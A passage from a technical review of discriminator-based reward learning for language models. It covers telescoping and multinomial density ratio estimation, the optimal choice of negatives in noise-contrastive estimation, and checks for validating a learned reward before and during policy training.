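holds for any π₁ that covers the demonstrations, even one that an inaccurate first reward produced, and the last term again comes from token probabilities. Self-play fine-tuning also draws new negatives from each improved model. Its gains from a second round are some evidence that the approach works on text, although self-play trains a model and not a separate reward.

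### One classifier with more than two classes

Each classifier in a telescoped chain is trained on two neighbouring waymarks, but all of them later score the same response. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch between training and use, but found no harm from it in their experiments. They suspected that sharing layers between the classifiers helped.

Srivastava and colleagues, including all three developers of the original method, later found a case where it causes large errors. They used three waymarks between the narrow Gaussians centred on −1 and 1. Each classifier was accurate on samples from its own training distributions. But on samples from the two original Gaussians, which most of the classifiers had never trained on, the individual estimates and their sum were badly off. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) makes a similar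 objection.

Their alternative trains one classifier to assign each sample to p, q or one of several auxiliary distributions. The classifier computes a score h for each class and applies a softmax. If the classes are equally common, the optimal classifier's h_p − h_q equals log(p/q) wherever any of the training distributions has mass. The auxiliary distributions should overlap with both p and q. In the one-dimensional tests, a single heavy-tailed distribution was enough.

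The following table gives estimates of divergences in nats, obtained by averaging the estimated log ratio over samples from p.

| Test | True value | Binary | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 1 dimension, further apart | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 dimensions | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 320 dimensions | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

The binary classifier estimates between 20 and 29 nats whatever the true value is, which fits the threshold that Rhodes and colleagues reported. A reward like this would hardly distinguish between a policy 100 nats from its starting point and one 300 nats away.

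The multinomial results are impressive, but these tests used quadratic scoring functions, the correct form for a ratio of Gaussians. A function of the correct form extrapolates well into regions with few samples, whereas a neural network might not. It is reassuring that the method stayed accurate when Srivastava and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with heavier-tailed distributions, and that with deep networks it matched the true value on a task with grids of handwritten characters. But they give no bound on the error, and they warn that the choice of auxiliary distributions strongly affects the result.

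For language models, the natural version has three classes: demonstrations, samples from the fine-tuned model and samples from the base model. Samples from partly trained policies could form a fourth. This would constrain the scores on more of the text the policy will write. It would not determine the ratio on text that is extremely rare under both the expert and q, because the examples there show only that both probabilities are tiny.

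The mismatch matters less for a chain through the fine-tuned model. Only one of its terms is learned, and a policy that starts from the fine-tuned model mostly writes text close to the training data of the classifier for that term. A policy that starts from the base model does not, and in that case the three-class version has a clear advantage.

### Continuous paths, and what has been tried on text

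As the number of waymarks goes to infinity, the sum of log ratios becomes an integral. The quantity to learn is then the time score, the rate at which the log density of a fixed input changes as the distribution moves along the path from q to p. One network can learn the time score for every point on the path.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation*, point out two weaknesses of earlier versions. When the supports of p and q barely overlap (the "support chasm"), simple interpolation leaves the ratio poorly defined. The time score can also grow without limit near the end of the path. They add random noise along the path to widen the support of the intermediate distributions, and a little Gaussian noise at both ends to keep the time score bounded. An optional step pairs nearby samples from p and q before interpolating. Their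 method estimated mutual information and densities better than earlier methods did.

Other recent work mostly improves speed and accuracy. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) gives the network an easier training target. On Gaussians whose means differ by 4 in every dimension, it was more accurate than earlier time-score training after the same number of steps, and each step took about 5 milliseconds instead of 15. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) approximates the integral in one step, whereas evaluating it normally requires many passes through the network for each input. Those passes would seriously slow down a reward that has to score every sampled response. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) notes that these remedies all require samples from both distributions, which a reward designer has.

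Chen and colleagues' method interpolates between inputs and adds Gaussian noise to them, so it does not apply directly to tokens. A developer could use it on embeddings, the numerical vectors a network uses to represent whole responses. The developer would then learn the ratio between two distributions of embeddings.

Masking is the closest equivalent of added noise for text. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) uses it with diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. A discriminator compares partly masked text from a fast student model and its slower teacher at every level of masking, and the resulting log density ratios serve as a reward for training the student. Masking can only reduce the KL divergence between the two sources. With 90% of a 300-token response masked, the discriminator compares about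 30 visible tokens, so the divergence is usually far smaller than for the full text. The teacher's samples take the place of demonstrations, which makes this the closest published method to a noise-smoothed reward for text.

Rhodes and colleagues thought telescoping was promising for language because it works on discrete data, but their tests used Gaussians and images, as did those of Srivastava and colleagues. Amalanshu and colleagues include models of text in their benchmarks, along with images and physics. They route the path between p and q through the third distribution, so that training includes samples like those the estimator will later score, and they report that this can reduce the error of several existing methods. In reward learning, the third distribution is the policy, so their change amounts to adding the policy's responses to the discriminator's training data.

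## Which negative distribution gives the most precise estimate

Even when the negatives are close enough to the demonstrations for the classifier to work, the learned reward has random error because the number of examples is finite. The size of this error depends on the distribution of the negatives. The large-sample theory of noise-contrastive estimation describes this error and contradicts a common belief about which noise is best.

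### The variance formula

The theory concerns a model of p_demo with a list of parameters θ, one value of which gives p_demo exactly. Estimates of θ from n demonstrations scatter around that value, and for large n their variance is a constant divided by n. This constant is the asymptotic variance. Gutmann and Hyvärinen derived it for NCE in their 2012 paper, and Chehab and colleagues restate it for normalised models:

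variance = (1/n) [ I⁻¹ − (1 + 1/ν) I⁻¹ m mᵀ I⁻¹ ]

m = Σ_y p_demo(y) (1 − D(y)) g(y)

I = Σ_y p_demo(y) (1 − D(y)) g(y) g(y)ᵀ

The vector g(y) is the Fisher score, the gradient of log p_demo(y) with respect to the parameters θ. It is unrelated to the reward score. If g(y) is large, a small change in θ noticeably changes the probability of y, so the frequency of y is informative about θ.

The matrix I sums this information over the demonstrations, weighting each one by 1 − D, the probability that a perfect classifier assigns to the demonstration being a negative. With ν = 1, a response 1,000 times more likely under the expert than under the negative generator has a weight of about 0.001, so demonstrations that the classifier recognises with confidence contribute almost nothing. If the negatives are very far from the demonstrations, nearly all the weights are tiny, so I is close to zero and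 its inverse is very large. This is another form of the density chasm.

The second term in the brackets reduces the variance. It appears because the developer fixes the numbers of demonstrations and negatives in advance, which removes one source of randomness.

When the negatives have exactly the distribution of the demonstrations, 1 − D is ν/(1 + ν) for every response. The Fisher score averages to zero under its own distribution, so m is zero, and I is ν/(1 + ν) times the ordinary Fisher information I_F. The formula becomes

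variance = (1 + 1/ν) I_F⁻¹ / n

Maximum likelihood has a variance of I_F⁻¹/n, the lowest that an unbiased estimator can reach. With q = p_demo, NCE therefore has twice that variance at one negative per demonstration (ν = 1) and 1.1 times that variance at ten (ν = 10). No noise distribution can bring the variance below that of maximum likelihood, so even the best one gives a variance at most 50% lower than q = p_demo does at ν = 1, and at most 9% lower at ν = 10.

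### The belief that noise should equal the data

Chehab and colleagues mention experiments in which moving the noise towards the data during training made NCE faster. They attribute this to lower variance than with generic noise, such as a best-fitting Gaussian. Such experiments show that close noise is better than distant noise, but not that identical noise (q = p_demo) is best. Many researchers assume that it is, and their usual argument comes from generative adversarial networks: a classifier learns most from the hardest task, and the task is hardest when noise and data are indistinguishable.

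The belief does hold when the model's shape is known and only its normalising constant Z is missing, a case considered in *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning*. If f is the unnormalised density and q = p_demo, then f(y)/q(y) equals Z for every sample, so the estimate has no error. With any other noise, the error grows with the harmonic divergence between noise and data, whereas Rhodes and colleagues had conjectured that the relevant distance was the KL divergence.

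For this problem NCE coincides with optimal bridge sampling, as Martino explains in his 2026 review. Bridge sampling is an older method for computing normalising constants from samples of two distributions. It has a use in reward learning, since the pairwise loss leaves an unknown constant c(x) in the reward for each prompt. The optimal bridge formula recovers that constant from the scores r alone:

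e^c = average over negatives of [ e^r / (e^r + ν e^c) ] ÷ average over demonstrations of [ 1 / (e^r + ν e^c) ]

The unknown e^c appears on both sides of the equation, so one starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the value stops changing. The calculation doesn't require the negative generator's token probabilities. In Martino's simulations with 40 samples and a one-dimensional Gaussian, this estimator was generally the most accurate of three when the starting guess was poor. But a typical dataset has one demonstration per prompt, so the estimate of c(x) for any single prompt will be rough.

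### The optimal noise

Once the shape of the distribution is unknown too, the best noise differs from the data. Chehab and colleagues could not minimise the variance formula exactly, because q appears inside both m and I in a complicated way. They simplified it by letting ν grow large. With N = νn negatives, the total variance over all parameters is then approximately

(1/n) tr(I_F⁻¹) + (1/N) Σ_y p_demo(y)² ‖I_F⁻¹ g(y)‖² / q(y)

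The first term is the variance of maximum likelihood. Only the second depends on q, and minimising it subject to q summing to one gives

q_opt(y) ∝ p_demo(y) ‖I_F⁻¹ g(y)‖

The best noise is thus the data distribution reweighted by how informative each response is about the parameters. When the Fisher score is near zero around a response, slightly different parameter values make that response equally likely. Its frequency does not help distinguish between those values, so negatives there are wasted.

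If the aim is an accurate distribution rather than accurate parameters, the weight becomes the square root of gᵀ I_F⁻¹ g. Chehab and colleagues derived the same two formulas for noise that differs only infinitesimally from the data. That derivation is less rigorous because it treats the small difference as constant across responses. The resulting noise can also vanish where data are common, which contradicts the assumption that it differs only infinitesimally from the data.

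For few negatives (ν close to zero), they offer only a conjecture, supported by a heuristic argument. For a model with one parameter, the conjectured best noise distribution is concentrated entirely on the points where p_demo × g² is largest. They acknowledge that this violates the condition that the noise must cover the data.

They worked out these results for Gaussians with one unknown parameter:

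| Unknown parameter | Best Gaussian noise, ν = 1 | Best noise of any shape, many negatives | Few negatives (conjecture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (true value 0, variance 1) | Mean shifted up or down by a fixed distance | Data density times \|x\| | All at √2, or all at −√2 |
| Variance (true value 1, mean 0) | Variance 3.84 times that of the data | Data density times \|x² − 1\| | At √5 and −√5, in any split |

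For estimating the variance, the best Gaussian noise has almost twice the standard deviation of the data. The best noise of any shape puts more weight on the centre and the tails, with a gap at one standard deviation from the mean, where a small change in the variance hardly changes the data's density. For estimating the correlation between two variables, the best noise has a negative correlation if the data have a slight positive one.

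Chehab and colleagues checked the formulas by adjusting the bars of a histogram until the variance stopped falling. The numerical optimum agreed with the formula at both extremes of ν and had a similar shape at ν = 1. In all three examples, the many-negatives formula also gave lower variance than q = p_demo at noise proportions far from the limit in which they derived it.

The gain is small, though. When estimating a Gaussian's mean with ν negatives per demonstration, choosing the noise by the formula lowers the estimate's variance from 1 + 1/ν times that of maximum likelihood to about 1 + 0.64/ν times. With ten negatives per demonstration, the factor falls from 1.10 to 1.06. When estimating the Gaussian's variance instead, it falls to about 1.05. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* also concludes that the improvement can be modest and that the optimal noise may be hard to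 sample from.

The gain should be smaller still for models with many parameters. For a Gaussian with d unknown means, when the goal is an accurate distribution, the weight is a point's distance from the centre, which is about the same for nearly all points in high dimensions. The optimal noise removes 36% of the error due to the negatives when d = 1, 5% when d = 10 and 0.5% when d = 100. A reward model with thousands of features would gain almost nothing if those features behaved like independent Gaussians. Rare or very uneven features do not behave this way, so the choice of negatives matters more for them.

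### A reward with one feature

Suppose the reward depends on a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether the response includes a worked example, and 90% of demonstrations have it. The distribution q then reduces to a single number, the share of negatives that have the feature.

The classifier's logit is a constant plus a weight w for responses with the feature. With two free numbers and two kinds of response, the fitted classifier reproduces the sample frequencies exactly, so

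w = logit(0.9) − logit(q)

where logit(p) is log[p/(1 − p)]. The log-odds of a share p, estimated from n samples, have a variance of about 1/(n p(1 − p)). With 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 negatives, the variance of w is therefore

1/(1,000 × 0.09) + 1/(1,000 × q(1 − q))

| Share of negatives with the feature (q) | Weight w | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.149 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.132 |
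| 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.123 |
| 0.01 | 6.79 | 0.335 |

The first term of the variance depends only on the demonstrations. The second is smallest at q = 0.5, where half the negatives have the feature. If only 1% of negatives have it, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten with the feature, and the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample happens to contain seven or thirteen.

The optimal-noise formula gives the same answer. With the log-odds of the feature as the parameter, the Fisher score is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for responses with the feature and −0.9 for those without. Multiplying the absolute values of these scores by the demonstration probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The two weights are equal, so q = 0.5. With one parameter, the optimal noise always puts half its probability where the score is positive and half where it is negative, because the score averages to zero over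 the data.

The conjecture for few negatives gives different advice, which is unsuitable for reward learning. Here p_demo × g² is 0.009 with the feature and 0.081 without, so under the conjecture all the negatives should lack the feature. That works for a normalised model, because its shares must add up to one. Such negatives are enough to estimate that 10% of demonstrations lack the feature, and the other 90% must then have it. A discriminator doesn't have this constraint, so without any negatives that have the feature, the standard error of w would be infinite.

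### How many negatives, and which loss

If demonstrations and negatives cost the same, the developer has a fixed total of T examples to divide between them. Chehab and colleagues show that when the negatives come from the demonstration distribution (q = p_demo), the variance is proportional to (1 + ν)²/(νT), where ν is the number of negatives per demonstration. The variance is lowest at ν = 1, and using three negatives per demonstration would raise it by a third.

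The best ratio of negatives to demonstrations depends on the negative distribution and is not one to one in general. In the one-feature example, the variance for a fixed total is lowest at 0.6 negatives per demonstration if q = 0.5 and at about 3 if q = 0.01, because measuring a feature's frequency takes more negatives when the feature is rare among them. In the Gaussian examples of Chehab and colleagues, the best proportion of negatives was usually below one half.

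Demonstrations usually cost far more than generated text. If one demonstration costs k times as much as a negative and q = p_demo, minimising 1/n + 1/N for n demonstrations and N negatives on a fixed budget gives √k negatives per demonstration. If an expert answer costs as much as 100 samples, the best ratio is therefore about ten negatives per demonstration. If the demonstrations are fixed and negatives cost almost nothing, more negatives always help, but by less and less. With ν negatives per demonstration, the variance is 2 times that of maximum likelihood at ν = 1, 1.33 times at 3, 1.10 times at 10 and 1.01 times at 100. These figures treat every example as independent, but many negatives for the same prompt provide less new information than the same number spread over new prompts.

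The loss should use the actual ratio ν of noise samples to data samples. Uehara, Matsuda and Komaki (2018), in *Analysis of Noise Contrastive Estimation from the Perspective of Asymptotic Variance*, proved that for any fixed noise distribution, the logistic loss with this ν gives the lowest asymptotic variance within a broad class of losses. The exponential loss that Liu and colleagues proposed for distant negatives is easier to optimise but gives somewhat less precise estimates.

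A developer who collects ten negatives per demonstration and then trains on balanced batches also departs from the optimum, and even unlimited negatives would not fully correct this. Nagai and Yano (2026), in *A unified approach for estimation of unnormalized models via Stein operators*, give a general condition that explains why. It applies to NCE and several other methods for unnormalised models, each of which sets the average of certain functions over the data to zero. In maximum likelihood, these functions are the Fisher scores. They prove that a method is asymptotically as precise as maximum likelihood if and only if its functions span the same space as the Fisher scores.

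With balanced batches, the classifier gives low weight to demonstrations it classifies easily, however many negatives there are, so the condition generally fails. With the true ratio, the weight 1 − D approaches 1 for every demonstration as ν grows, and the condition holds in the limit. In the one-feature example, the condition holds for any weights because every zero-mean function of a two-valued feature is a multiple of the Fisher score. Balancing probably loses little precision when demonstrations and negatives overlap well.

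Uehara and colleagues also found a way to reduce the error without more negatives. Even when the developer knows the parameter values in q's formula, estimating them from the sampled negatives and using the estimates in the classifier gives a lower error than using the known values.

The one-feature example shows why using an estimate of q can give a more precise result than using its true value. Suppose the true q is 0.5 but 520 of the 1,000 negatives happen to have the feature. The classifier compares the demonstrations with this sample, so w comes out as logit(0.9) − logit(0.52) = 2.12 instead of 2.20. To recover the log-odds for the demonstrations, the developer adds back the log-odds for the negatives. Adding the true value, logit(0.5) = 0, leaves an error of 0.08, while adding the estimate from the sample, logit(0.52) = 0.08, removes it. Uehara and colleagues proved that estimating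 the noise distribution from the sampled negatives lowers the variance in general, and that it is as precise as maximum likelihood when the noise has the same distribution and parametric form as the data.

For text, the method would require fitting another language model to the negatives and using its probabilities in place of the generator's. Generating more negatives reduces the same part of the error and is much simpler. The method also depends on adding log q back, so it doesn't help a developer who uses the plain logit as the reward.

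### From density estimates to rewards

The standard errors in the one-feature table are not directly comparable, because the target of reward learning changes with q. At q = 0.9 the true weight is zero, so even a precise estimate of it would be useless for ranking responses. Dividing each weight by its standard error doesn't solve the problem, because a larger weight raises the ratio but is not an aim in itself. The ratio is highest at q = 0.01, where it is 20.

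A fairer comparison uses the policy that the reward produces. Training at β = 1 adds w to the policy's log-odds of using the feature, so an error in w causes an error in the share of the policy's responses that have the feature. When that share is near 90%, its error is about 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times the error in w.

| Share of negatives with the feature (q) | Final share, policy starts at q | Final share, policy starts at 80% |
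|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% ± 1.3 points | 80% |
| 0.8 | 90% ± 1.2 points | 90% |
| 0.5 | 90% ± 1.1 points | 97.3% |
| 0.01 | 90% ± 3.0 points | 99.97% |

The middle column gives one standard error. The last column gives the target, which is where a perfectly estimated reward would lead. If the reference policy uses the feature 80% of the time, switching from matched negatives to the statistically optimal ones lowers the standard error by 0.1 points and moves the target by 7.3 points. Matching the negatives to the reference policy therefore matters far more than minimising the variance.

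The optimal-noise theory applies directly to rewards only when responses are short enough that the reward can be corrected safely with log q and log π_ref. The trade-off then disappears, and the middle column applies from any starting point.

With matched negatives at β = 1, the trained policy is NCE's estimate of p_demo. The expected KL divergence between the two is therefore the error that Chehab and colleagues calculate for distributions. For a reward with d parameters and negatives close to the demonstrations, it is about

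d (1 + 1/ν) / (2n) nats

A linear reward on 4,096 frozen features, trained on 25,600 demonstrations (the number Sun and van der Schaar had for their Harmless task) and as many negatives, has an expected error of 0.16 nats. Ten negatives per demonstration would reduce this to 0.09. If the fine-tuned model already matched the expert, reinforcement learning on this reward would make it worse by the expected error. Reward learning can only help if the fine-tuned model's divergence from the expert exceeds the estimation error. Regularising the reward, for example by penalising large weights, reduces the error but also shrinks real differences.

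The calculation assumes that some setting of the parameters gives the true ratio. Chehab and colleagues and Uehara and colleagues all make this assumption, and a reward model is unlikely to satisfy it. When no setting is exactly right, q also determines where the reward is most accurate. The second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the logit of a response is

ν p_demo q / (p_demo + ν q)

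which is never more than the smaller of p_demo and νq. A reward model with limited capacity therefore fits the ratio best on responses that both the expert and the negative generator often write. With matched negatives, these are responses that the policy can already produce and that training should make it produce more often. Negatives chosen to be informative about the parameters could shift accuracy towards unusual responses that the policy never writes.

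Uehara and colleagues also assume that the statistician chose the noise without looking at the data. Negatives from a fine-tuned model violate this assumption because supervised fine-tuning builds the generator from the demonstrations. The paper's variance formulas are then only approximate, which is another reason to split the demonstrations between fine-tuning and the discriminator.

The advice on the number of negatives carries over more easily. Changing ν shifts the target only by the known constant log ν, so extra negatives reduce error without changing what the reward means. The little evidence from text fits the theory. In Wang and colleagues' self-play training, three base-model negatives per demonstration worked better than one.

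The theory also supports using varied negatives, within the limits set by matching. The negatives' part of the variance is 4/N at q = 0.5 and only 6.25/N at 0.2 or 0.8, but 101/N at 0.01. The shares therefore don't need precise tuning, but a feature that almost all or almost none of the negatives have takes many more negatives to measure equally well. In Martino's simulations, which used between 1 and 100 samples from each distribution, noise much narrower than the data markedly worsened the estimates under every loss he tried. The logistic loss is optimal for large samples, but other losses sometimes beat it in these small ones. For a language model, the equivalent of narrow noise is a low sampling temperature. If the policy will sample at temperature 1, generating the negatives at temperature 1 gives both variety and a match.

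No choice of negatives can make up for a behaviour being rare in the demonstrations. If 1% of 1,000 demonstrations contain a safety warning, the weight for warnings has a standard error of at least 0.32, even with unlimited negatives of the best kind. Reducing that to 0.10 would take 10,000 demonstrations.

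## Testing the reward before and during policy training

A developer cannot compare a learned reward with the true log density ratio, because p_demo has no known formula. But the ratio's definition determines what several averages should be, so the developer can check the reward against those values on held-out demonstrations and negatives before training a policy on it. Other tests need samples from the policy, because a discriminator can pass every check on data like its training data and still rank the policy's responses badly.

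### Two averages that should equal 1

Take the logit of a discriminator trained with the binary loss, add log ν back, and call the result r. If r equals log(p_demo/q) exactly, exp(r) averages 1 over the negatives for any prompt, as noted for the binary loss. By the same reasoning, exp(−r) averages 1 over the demonstrations:

average of exp(−r) over demonstrations = Σ_y p_demo(y) × q(y)/p_demo(y) = Σ_y q(y) = 1

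Both averages stay at 1 when the developer pools many prompts, so one demonstration per prompt is enough. These should be prompts that were not used to train the discriminator.

The two averages together indicate what kind of error a reward has. With the SFT negatives of the four-type example, some common errors have these effects:

| Error in the reward | Average of exp(r), negatives | Average of exp(−r), demonstrations |
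|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every r twice too large | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| Every r half the right size | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Every r too high by 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.61 |

An overconfident discriminator raises both averages, and an underconfident one lowers both slightly. If the overall level is wrong, one average rises and the other falls. For example, with nine negatives per demonstration, forgetting to add log 9 back gives averages of 0.11 and 9.

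Poor coverage also lowers the averages. If the negative generator can't produce some of the expert's responses, the first average equals the share of demonstrations it can produce, which may be close to zero for top-k sampling. The second average equals the share of negatives that the expert might have written. It can be below 1 without harm, since a negative generator may produce responses that no expert would.

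Passing both checks is weak evidence that the reward is correct. A reward of zero for every response passes them perfectly, and so does a reward that captures the correct ratio for formatting and nothing else. The averages can reveal a wrong scale or level, but not differences that the discriminator missed.

Developers who retrain the discriminator during policy training often use the pairwise loss. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025), this loss gave a three-billion-parameter student a score of 48.9 from a GPT-4o judge, compared with 47.9 for the binary loss. However, the pairwise loss leaves a free constant c(x) for each prompt, so exp(r) averages e^c(x) over the negatives for that prompt. To correct for this, the developer can sample many negatives for each test prompt, subtract the log of that average from the scores, and then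 check the demonstrations.

### When a few samples decide the average

These averages can be very hard to estimate. For example, suppose r has a normal distribution over the negatives, with mean −K, where K is the KL divergence in nats. Because exp(r) must average 1, the variance is 2K, and half of that average comes from negatives with r above K. One negative in 44 has r above K when K is 2, one in 1,300 when K is 5, and one in 260,000 when K is 10.

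At 10 nats, a perfect reward tested on 10,000 negatives will therefore usually give an average far below 1. Occasionally the sample will include a negative with an r of 12, which alone adds 16 to the average. The developer should check how much of the total comes from the few largest samples. If most of it does, the average is weak evidence about the reward. A low average with no large samples may only mean that the test didn't draw any of the rare negatives with high r.

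Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020) faced the same problem in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, a longer account of the residual models described earlier. They note that the first average equals 1 at the optimum, but they estimated it anyway because training may stop short of the optimum. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average. They paired this estimate with a second one, computed from the averages obtained by leaving out one sample at a time, which is too high for large samples. A wide gap between the two estimates is a sign that the sample is too small.

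A third identity avoids extreme values altogether:

average of (1 − D) over demonstrations = ν × average of D over negatives

Both sides equal the sum of ν p_demo q/(p_demo + νq), and every term in the averages lies between 0 and 1. However, this test is less sensitive to errors in the scale of r. If every r in the example is twice its correct value, the two sides are 0.43 and 0.46, a difference too small to detect with a small test set. If every r is too high by 0.5, they are 0.35 and 0.58. The network can adjust a constant in its last layer, so training usually makes the identity hold on the training data. Only held-out data can therefore test it.

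### Calibration

A discriminator is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of held-out responses with D near 0.8 should be demonstrations. To test this, the developer sorts the responses into bins by D and checks the fraction of demonstrations in each. The test data must have the same ν as the training loss, or the developer must correct the logits for the difference.

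Calibration is a stricter test than the two averages because it checks the ratio at each score level. When the two sources cover the same responses, a calibrated discriminator also passes both average checks. If the discriminator's only problem is overconfidence, fitting a slope and an intercept to its logits on held-out data will correct most of the error. This correction doesn't affect best-of-N, but it does affect reinforcement learning.

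Errors can cancel out in a single calibration curve. The discriminator may be too confident about long responses and too cautious about short ones, so the developer should repeat the test for different response lengths and kinds of prompt.

The test also has too little data at high scores. At a logit of 7 with ν = 1, there should be about 1,100 demonstrations for every negative, so a thousand held-out examples of each class are too few to tell whether the logit should have been 7 or 15. Most logits on long responses may be in this range, which is another instance of the density chasm. The test covers only the kinds of text in the held-out data, so it can't show whether the reward is accurate on unusual text that the policy may write later.

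### Separating two sources and ranking one model's responses

Developers most easily mistake a poor reward for a good one when it separates demonstrations from negatives with high accuracy. The usual measure of this accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a random demonstration scores higher than a random negative (0.5 at chance).

The clearest example comes from PARED, a method that Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) present in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Its discriminator receives only eight numbers per response: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, five topic proportions, and the length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, and the reward is log D. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, not from humans as the title suggests. GPT-5.1 answered each prompt once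 under instructions for adult users and once under instructions for children.

Wiliński and colleagues first trained one discriminator per audience against responses from the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The held-out AUC was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. They then drew 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B to each of 400 new prompts per audience and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the highest-scoring response with another chosen at random. Excluding ties, the highest-scoring response won 54.1% of comparisons for adults, 62.7% for children and 58.2% overall. The 95% interval for adults runs from 48.8% to 59.3%, so selection may not have helped for that audience.

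They suspect that the 16 candidates were too similar for selection to help much. One of their control experiments suggests another reason. When GPT-5.1 wrote both classes, with the demonstration instructions for one and neutral instructions for the other, the AUC was only 0.676, compared with 0.875 for the two audiences pooled in the main experiment. About half of the discriminator's advantage over chance disappeared when both classes had the same author. Cues that separate GPT-5.1 from GPT-OSS-20B help little in choosing among GPT-OSS-20B's own responses. Sun and van der Schaar suspected the same weakness in their rewards.

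A reward can separate demonstrations from negatives well without being able to rank the negatives by quality. Suppose demonstrations score 2 points higher than negatives on average, and scores within each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is then 0.92, whether the variation among the negatives reflects their quality or is pure noise. If it is pure noise, best-of-16 selection is a random draw.

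Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, argue that the pairwise loss penalizes score differences within a group of generated responses. They prove that for any fixed average score, equal scores give the lowest loss. For example, if a demonstration scores 2 and two generated responses score −1 and 1, the average loss is 0.18. If both responses score 0, which gives the same average score, the loss is 0.13.

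This result holds only for one demonstration and one group of responses. Across a whole dataset, the loss is still lower when responses that resemble what the expert tends to write score higher, so the optimal pairwise reward is still the log density ratio. The result does mean that the loss penalises variation that doesn't help identify the author. In their training runs, 8% to 9% of groups had a reward standard deviation below 0.15 times the overall one. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it magnifies small reward errors in these groups.

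Their remedy adds a penalty that pushes each group's rewards towards a fixed bell-shaped distribution. It reduced the share of groups with nearly flat rewards to below 2%, and each remaining flat group consisted of eight identical responses. But a log density ratio should be flat when the policy matches the expert, so a reward trained this way no longer measures that ratio. Removing the division by the standard deviation prevents the amplification without changing what the reward measures.

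Conversely, a discriminator whose accuracy is near chance can still rank answers well. Bou and colleagues trained a model on four-digit multiplication with the discriminator's probability as its only reward. As the model improved, the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, but its scores stayed correlated with how close an answer was to the correct product. The correlation was stronger for larger discriminators. With a four-billion-parameter discriminator, the model reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 93.8% when trained on correctness itself. The task was probably unusually favourable, because an answer that is just a number leaves little room for stylistic cues.

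To test ranking directly, a developer needs several responses to each prompt from the model that the reward will score. The most informative test compares the reward's ranking with a trusted judgement on a few hundred of these groups of responses. If no such judgement is available, training two discriminators on different halves of the data and comparing their rankings at least shows how much of the ranking is noise. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) compared two discriminators trained with different mixtures of negatives and found an average rank correlation of 0.80 across 128 prompts with eight responses each. They attribute the disagreement to the negatives, but without a comparison between two runs of the same recipe, part of it could be ordinary training noise.

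### Scoring text from another generator

Developers may want to train one discriminator and reuse it for other models. Bakhtin and colleagues studied this in 2020 with models that are very small by current standards. Their discriminators judged whether 20 or 40 tokens at the beginning or end of a 160-token passage came from a person or a language model.

They first changed the generator's architecture and kept the same Wikipedia text. The convolutional and transformer generators predicted text about equally well, with perplexities of 35.4 and 33.5.

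| Negatives in training | Accuracy on convolutional text | Accuracy on transformer text |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 92.9% | 81.2% |
| Transformer | 86.5% | 87.9% |

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that training on the stronger generator makes a discriminator more robust, but the apparent advantage in their experiment comes almost entirely from the difficulty of the test text. A discriminator trained on transformer text loses only 1.4 points when it moves to convolutional text, while one trained on convolutional text loses 11.7 points when it moves to transformer text. Transformer text is harder to detect whatever the training data, so a fairer comparison tests both discriminators on the same text. The one trained on the other generator then scores 6.4 points lower on convolutional text and 6.7 points lower on transformer text.

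Changing the subject matter lowered accuracy more. A discriminator trained on fiction was 91.7% accurate on new fiction, 63.5% on news and 59.1% on Wikipedia. One trained on news was 88.4% accurate on news but 60.6% on fiction. Training on all three sources restored accuracy to 90.4% on fiction, 88.5% on news and 80.9% on Wikipedia, about as good as or better than training on each source alone. This is a good reason to collect demonstrations and negatives for reward learning on every kind of prompt the policy will be given.

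The hardest test applied a larger discriminator, trained on the three sources, to text from four sizes of GPT-2. The discriminator had not been trained on GPT-2's output or on the kind of human text used in the test.

| GPT-2 model | Top-k sampling | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 137 million parameters | 93% | 66% |
| 380 million | 88% | 55% |
| 762 million | 84% | 64% |
| 1,542 million | 79% | 61% |

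The sampling method affected the discriminator's accuracy more than an elevenfold difference in model size did. After fine-tuning on text from the smallest GPT-2, generated with both sampling methods, the discriminator was at least 90% accurate on text from all the larger GPT-2 models. A small amount of data from the right model family and domain therefore helped more than a large amount from elsewhere.

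A discriminator that stays accurate on a new generator's responses does not necessarily give a reusable reward. It may recognise every machine-written response and still have the wrong density ratio for that generator.

Newer evidence comes from policies that change during training. Before each of 748 updates, Ma and colleagues measured how well the discriminator separated GPT-5 Chat's responses from new responses by the current policy. Accuracy averaged 89%, so a discriminator usually still works after the policy has moved one step. But accuracy fell below chance six times, with a low of 41%. When half of each training batch came from a pool of comparisons covering only about 16 recent steps, accuracy fell below chance once.

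The pool also changed the reward by making its negative distribution an even mixture of current and recent policies. Students trained this way scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher on average according to three judges, and all 24 comparisons favoured the pool. The proof that pooling reduces error in the reward assumes that the bias from older negatives is smaller than the reduction in variance, so most of the support for pooling comes from the experiments.

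### Freezing the discriminator or refitting it

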